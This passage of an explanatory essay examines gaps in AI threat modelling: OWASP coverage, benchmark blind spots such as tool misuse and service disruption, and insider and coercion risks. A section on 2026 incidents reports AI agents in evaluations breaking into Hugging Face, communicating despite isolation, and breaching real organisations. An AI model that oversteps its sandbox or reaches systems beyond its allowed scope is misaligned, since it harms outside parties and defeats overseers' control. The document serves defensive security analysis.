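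An exclusion can also let a vendor's claim about a product stay true after customers have lost the protection they bought it for. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel didn't add TEE.fail to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and that AMD planned no firmware updates. A hospital that relied on security updates to learn about new problems could easily miss this one. Checking the machine's status wouldn't help either, because the Intel machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked was rated fully up to date.

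Titles and summaries often leave exclusions out. Wang and colleagues promise "Provable Safety Under Extreme Threat Models" in their title, but their threat model excludes anyone who tampers with the hardware. The abstract says the guarantee holds under the defined threat model, but doesn't explain what that model is. According to the ZKPROV abstract, users can verify that a model learned from a reliable dataset, but it doesn't mention that they must trust whoever approved the dataset. NVIDIA does better in one respect, because the summary directly below its "zero trust" headline lists several things that the containers don't protect.

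Some buyers ignore exclusions even when vendors state them. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain services that let any machine join if it passed attestation, regardless of who owned it or where it was, although hardware makers don't promise full protection against physical attacks. One of the affected services processes millions of dollars each month. Similarly, the *Security model* of PyPI, the main public index of Python software, warns that people are tempted to treat an attestation as proof that a package is trustworthy, when it shows only where the package came from.

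Defenders of confidential computing can reply that excluding physical attacks is reasonable for most customers. The forum post accepts that most threat models can rely on physical protection like that at Google data centres, which have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She considers it a mistake to promise customers that they no longer need to trust the host, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. In her view, the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

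This is a good defence of the exclusion, but it supports a weaker claim than "zero trust". A vendor could state the claim and its main exclusion in one sentence: "This server protects your model from administrators who log in remotely, but not from someone who can open the case." The AI company in the earlier example would then know to ask who has access to the hospital's server room.

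## What threat models miss without saying so

A reader can find an unstated omission only by comparing the threat model with something else, such as a list of known attacks, a survey of how companies use AI, or a record of incidents. Researchers have now made several such comparisons.

### Three methods applied to one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested whether methods designed for AI find the threats that security specialists already know about. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers down to eight, and chose three methods, all published in 2024:

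- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which applies STRIDE to a system's data, model, environment and processes;
- ADMIn, which looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a tool that adds AI-specific parts, such as prompts, to a data-flow diagram and draws on MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP catalogue.

They applied all three to a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. Three of the system's ten processes use language models hosted by Microsoft. They then compared the results with the 2025 OWASP list of ten risks, nine of which applied to the system.

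| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
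| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three methods missed the same five categories, so combining them would not have found those categories. Most of the missed threats concern a model's output and what happens after it, while the methods mostly found threats to what goes into the model. For example, the model could misread a PDF and put a wrong price into a customer's report. An analyst who only looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs has no particular reason to think of this.

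The supply chain gap has a similar cause. None of the methods let analysts mark third-party software libraries or packaged components on their diagrams, even though the company relies on another company's model. STRIDE-GPT also covered the threats to AP2 unevenly.

Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated each method. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including how well it revealed AI-specific threats and how little effort it would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, which fits the pattern in the table. The methods were useful to the company despite these gaps. The developers said the most valuable threats to learn about were prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure, and one said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

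The study covers a single system, and the researchers had to decide which threats matched which OWASP category. They assigned a category only when the match was clear, which may have understated coverage. The developers scored the methods from a report without using them, so their scores are first impressions. The results are also weak evidence about newer methods such as MATRA, which focuses heavily on what an agent can do with its tools, the main concern of the "excessive agency" category.

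### Attacks that public benchmarks don't test

Developers often test models against benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks or harmful requests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked whether six public benchmarks together cover the attacks that researchers have described.

Researchers used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a list of 507 entries. Of these, 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for discovering attacks. The list includes 106 entries that the researchers added and that no paper in their collection mentioned, such as malicious instructions in a calendar invitation.

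They then placed the entries in a grid, with four rows for what the attacker wants and six columns for how the attacker gets past a defence, for example by disguising a request or hiding instructions in outside data. The table shows the rows, with the three benchmarks the researchers examined most closely.

| What the attacker wants | Entries | Benchmarks that test for it |
|---|---|---|
| To make the model produce harmful output | 377 | HarmBench |
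| To misuse the system's tools | 68 | InjecAgent, AgentDojo |
| To extract secret information | 35 | InjecAgent, AgentDojo |
| To disrupt the service | 27 | None |

The other three benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks tests for disrupted service or covers the column for attacks on a model's internals, such as interfering with how it chooses its next token.

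These gaps matter because attacks of both kinds can work. One published attack made models generate 46 times as many tokens. At that rate, a letter that normally cost a hospital two cents to generate could cost 92 cents, and a stranger might trigger the attack by e-mail. An attack on model internals succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% on the same requests for GCG, a well-known attack that HarmBench does include. But some attacks on internals need deeper access than an ordinary customer has, so they matter more to companies that run or publish their own models.

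The benchmarks cover at most six of the grid's 24 cells, or 25%. But those cells contain about 80% of the entries, because researchers have mostly studied the attacks that the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that the higher one measures research attention rather than importance. This is a fair objection, but counting cells doesn't measure importance either, since it gives a cell with one obscure attack the same weight as one with a hundred common ones. Whichever percentage is used, no benchmark tests for disrupted service.

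Some of the sorting is debatable. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether instructions hidden in outside data can make an agent leak information, but the cell for such attacks is empty in the researchers' list. They may have filed these attacks under misuse of tools. A second language model sorted a sample of 200 attacks and put 80.5% in the same cell and 94.5% in the same row as in the original sorting.

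The audit itself leaves out attacks during training, such as poisoning. It covers only public benchmarks, so companies' private tests may fill some of the gaps. It also treats spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to attacks on a model in use, though the hospital's threat model included both, as a fake model server and deleted logs.

### Attackers who appear mainly in research papers

A threat model can also miss real attackers by describing unrealistic ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed papers on defending classifiers against altered inputs. Well over fifty of them used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within the small distance ε described earlier.

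Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and they couldn't find a convincing one. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, can crop the picture heavily because the viewers are on the pirate's side. A malware author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than calculating a subtle pattern of stickers.

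The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference, but for most images it is a large change by these measures.

Carlini and colleagues argue for testing models with small changes because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. That argument still holds, but it only justifies using the test to find weak models. A model that passes may still have no defence against an attacker who isn't limited to small changes.

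In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined the research literature, 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection, and entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They concluded that actual attackers use simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output, and calculating it normally requires access to the model's weights.

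*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It asked which parts of their systems outsiders can access and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. Each of the six was possible against some of the systems. But an attack that alters inputs with full knowledge of the model was possible against only 4.1% of them, compared with 34.6% for an attack without that knowledge.

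Survey respondents also said how many queries an outsider could send to the model. The table lists their answers alongside the number of queries that attacks in earlier papers needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Papers on altered inputs | Papers on copying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100–1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000–100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
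| More than 100,000 | 1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |
| No answer | 19% | – | – |

Most of the attacks on inputs need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few practitioners set a limit in that range, and they tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. The attacks can still do harm, because one that needs 100 queries can also run against a system that allows more, and about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100.

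Similarly, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change 10–30% of the training data, whereas 72% of practitioners said outsiders had no access to theirs. But almost half of them fine-tuned a model that someone else had made, and an attacker could poison that model without touching the practitioner's data. The three methods in the industrial case study missed this kind of supply chain threat.

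These criticisms are compatible, because researchers often gave the attacker too much information and too little freedom. A hospital that copied their assumptions might spend its budget defending against an expert who has stolen the model's weights and calculates invisible changes to scans, and overlook someone who sends it a false scan.

Papers also rarely mention such problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. More than half of the papers had, at least in part, an inappropriate threat model, meaning they didn't properly consider attacks on the machine learning itself. Across all ten mistakes, the papers discussed only 22% of the instances the reviewers found.

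### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The criticism still applies to some systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection, where attackers normally can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and can't freely change one property of network traffic without affecting others. The paper argues that simple alterations that require no knowledge of the model are a more practical threat, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

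*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a partial answer to the criticism. It allows that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever works best, but assumes the attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack. On this view, researchers use gradients to find weaknesses that a more patient attacker could find by trial and error. This is plausible if the attacker can try many inputs, but less so if outsiders can't query the system.

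Language models have changed the situation more, because someone who attacks the hospital's agent by e-mail needs neither its weights nor its gradients. The market-report company is exposed in the same way, and both methods that covered prompt injection flagged prompt injection for every process they examined. Researchers now pay more attention to such attacks. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, attacks that misuse a system's tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026. But gradient attacks remain prominent, and GCG, which relies on gradients, appears in 376 of the 932 papers.

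Companies also combine models in ways that a test of one model won't cover. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that flaws often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate doesn't fix them. For example, if one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next model may receive data it wasn't designed to handle.

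### The AI as an actor inside the trust boundary

Most of the designs discussed so far, including Bicakci's grant-scoring system, place the AI inside the trust boundary. The exceptions are the rule checker and AP2, which treat the AI as a possible attacker.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the machine's operator, but it doesn't by itself limit what the program can do to the outside world. The hospital's confidential virtual machine, for example, has a network connection so it can receive letters and return drafts. Confining an AI requires a different kind of isolation, and two incidents in 2026 showed how that isolation can fail.

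In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents could communicate with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. Two assumptions had therefore failed: that the agents couldn't affect systems outside the evaluation, and that each worked alone.

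The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. The failed assumption was that the settings confined each test to its intended targets.

Someone who used Hugging Face in June 2026 might have listed criminals, foreign states and dishonest employees as possible attackers of the site, but probably not another company's safety test. Although the hospital has no connection with either evaluation, it may download its models from Hugging Face, so an isolation failure at OpenAI could affect its supply chain.

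Attestation could help catch a misconfigured test if the hardware's report covered the network settings, but someone would still have to approve the right settings in advance. A more direct check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before the AI starts, and again whenever the settings change.

AI agents may also weaken the argument that attackers prefer simple methods. Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing an attacker's potential gain against the effort an attack requires. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, so they suggest blocking anyone who repeatedly sends suspicious inputs. An agent can keep trying after a person would get bored, and its operator can run many copies. An attack that was too laborious for a person in 2022 may therefore be worthwhile with an agent.

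### Insiders, coerced signers and institutions

A signature shows that someone used a key, but not why. Of the eleven scope statements compared earlier, eight don't address corrupted or mistaken people. This is reasonable for some of them. For example, a design for encrypting memory has no officials who approve anything. But wherever people sign models, data or rules, the threat model should cover a signer who acts in bad faith.

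The ByteDance intern's sabotage, mentioned earlier, is a documented insider attack. The company could have required a second person to approve each change, which would have forced the intern to deceive or recruit a colleague. This requirement helps less if the second person routinely approves changes without reviewing them.

A signer may also be honest but under pressure. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed, so the order effectively required Apple's signature too. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request the next month after getting into the phone another way. If Apple had complied, the signature would have been valid, and the phone could not have detected that Apple had signed under compulsion.

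A government could put the same pressure on a company that signs AI models or certifies servers. Requiring signatures from organisations in different countries would make coercion harder, because one court couldn't order all of them to sign. A public log could also let outsiders notice a version of a model that the company never announced.

Sometimes the threat comes from the institution that writes the threat model. In 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had failed to comply with data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. Signing the dataset wouldn't have prevented this, because the hospital would have signed it.

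A patient needs a different threat model from the hospital's. The hospital asks who might steal or alter its letters, but the patient also wants to know whether the hospital is allowed to use them at all. ZKPROV can't answer that question because it assumes the approver is honest. An independent body with the power to inspect the hospital's decisions could answer it, if that body does its job.

### Systems that change and harms with no attacker

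A threat model that is accurate when finished can be wrong a month later. For example, a company that assessed GPT-4o just before the April 2025 update would soon have been using a different model from the one it assessed. Signed permissions like Zhou's can detect a new tool, but the hosted model behind an agent can change while the tool list stays the same.

Evtimov and colleagues criticise the related habit of holding the attacker's abilities fixed so that researchers can compare defences on one benchmark. Defences with high scores have repeatedly failed once an attacker learned how they worked. An old score is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will resist an attacker who has studied it since the test.

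Harm can also occur without any attacker. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. If Air Canada had signed the model, run it in attested hardware and proved that it produced the answer, every check would have passed, because nobody had tampered with the chatbot.

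Security methods tend to miss harms that involve no attacker because they start from what an attacker might do. In the industrial case study, none of the three methods identified misinformation as a threat, although a business that sells market reports clearly needs them to be accurate. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose that analysts identify where a false output could spread, who is responsible for checking it, and where people are likely to trust it too much.

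In the hospital, the model might omit a penicillin allergy from a draft letter. A doctor who has approved two hundred good drafts might approve this one without reading it closely, and a pharmacist might rely on the letter because a doctor signed it. An analyst could mark the doctor's approval as a control on the data-flow diagram and ask how often it catches errors. The hospital could measure this by checking a sample of approved letters against patients' records.

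### Is it fair to expect a complete list?

Defenders of existing methods can rightly reply that no list of threats is complete. 106 entries that Iyer and colleagues thought worth including were missing from 932 papers on attacks, and nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented. Longer lists also take longer to work through, and a small company that tried to address every conceivable threat might never finish.

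But the five categories missing from the case study were on a free, well-known list of ten that specialists had already published. The reply excuses failing to foresee a new threat, but not failing to check that list. A team that considers supply chain attacks and decides to do nothing about them can record that decision in one line, which gives customers and auditors a stated exclusion to question.

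**Tool support** makes the work easier but can leave the same gaps. ThreatFinderAI was the only one of the three methods with a dedicated tool, and the developers liked it best, but it missed the same five categories as ADMIn. Combining tools helps only if they cover different threats. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that runs test attacks on a language-model application and covers five of the ten OWASP categories, including two that ThreatFinderAI missed: excessive agency and system prompt leakage. A company that used both would cover six of the nine categories relevant to the case study. It would still miss supply chain, improper output handling and misinformation, which Maiorano says his simple test servers can't reproduce.

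Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest tools that build diagrams from a program's source code and bill of materials, which could make third-party models and libraries visible. For the other gaps, a checklist may be enough. Going through the OWASP list at the end of the analysis would have prompted the analysts to consider all five missing categories, though it wouldn't have shown them how each one might occur in their system.

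**Regular revision** deals with change, but only if someone does it. The developers in the survey wanted threat modelling to fit into the ticket system they already used. A ticket to give an agent a new tool could also require someone to update the threat model. This seems more reliable than an annual review because it ties the update to the change that makes it necessary. It wouldn't catch unannounced changes by the model provider, so the hospital would also need to repeat a fixed set of tests on the model. The study didn't measure whether the developers kept up such a routine.

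**Incident data** can show which attacks happen, as the phishing pages did for Apruzzese and colleagues, but it is hard to collect. Security teams track software flaws by CVE identifiers, which are numbers from a shared public catalogue. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) consider what would happen if machine learning flaws received these numbers too. They think it could connect researchers, who know about the flaws, with the people who run the systems, who often don't.

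However, Spring and colleagues point out that configuration mistakes often never receive a CVE identifier, so a record based on these identifiers would probably have left out Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. An analyst who searched for an attack by one name could also miss many reports of it, since the papers in Iyer and colleagues' collection refer to GCG by 29 different names. Incident data only covers attacks that someone noticed and reported, so it is a poor guide to quiet theft or new threats.

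**Recorded assumptions** are the most direct remedy for the failures of isolation. "The agents can't reach the internet" is a short sentence that someone can test. The hospital could add these rows to its register:

| Assumption | If it fails | How the hospital might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The test version of the agent can't reach outside systems | A test harms another organisation | A trial connection to an outside address succeeds |
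| No single person can approve and sign a model | An insider can release a sabotaged version | The signing log shows the same person in both roles |
| The provider hasn't changed the model since the last assessment | The assessment describes a different system | A fixed set of test letters produces different results |
| Doctors read each draft before they approve it | False statements reach patients and pharmacists | A sample of approved letters doesn't match the records |

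A register can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. People from outside the team can help find these assumptions because they don't share its habits. A pharmacist, for example, may know that doctors approve letters in batches at the end of a shift, which a security engineer is unlikely to learn from a data-flow diagram.
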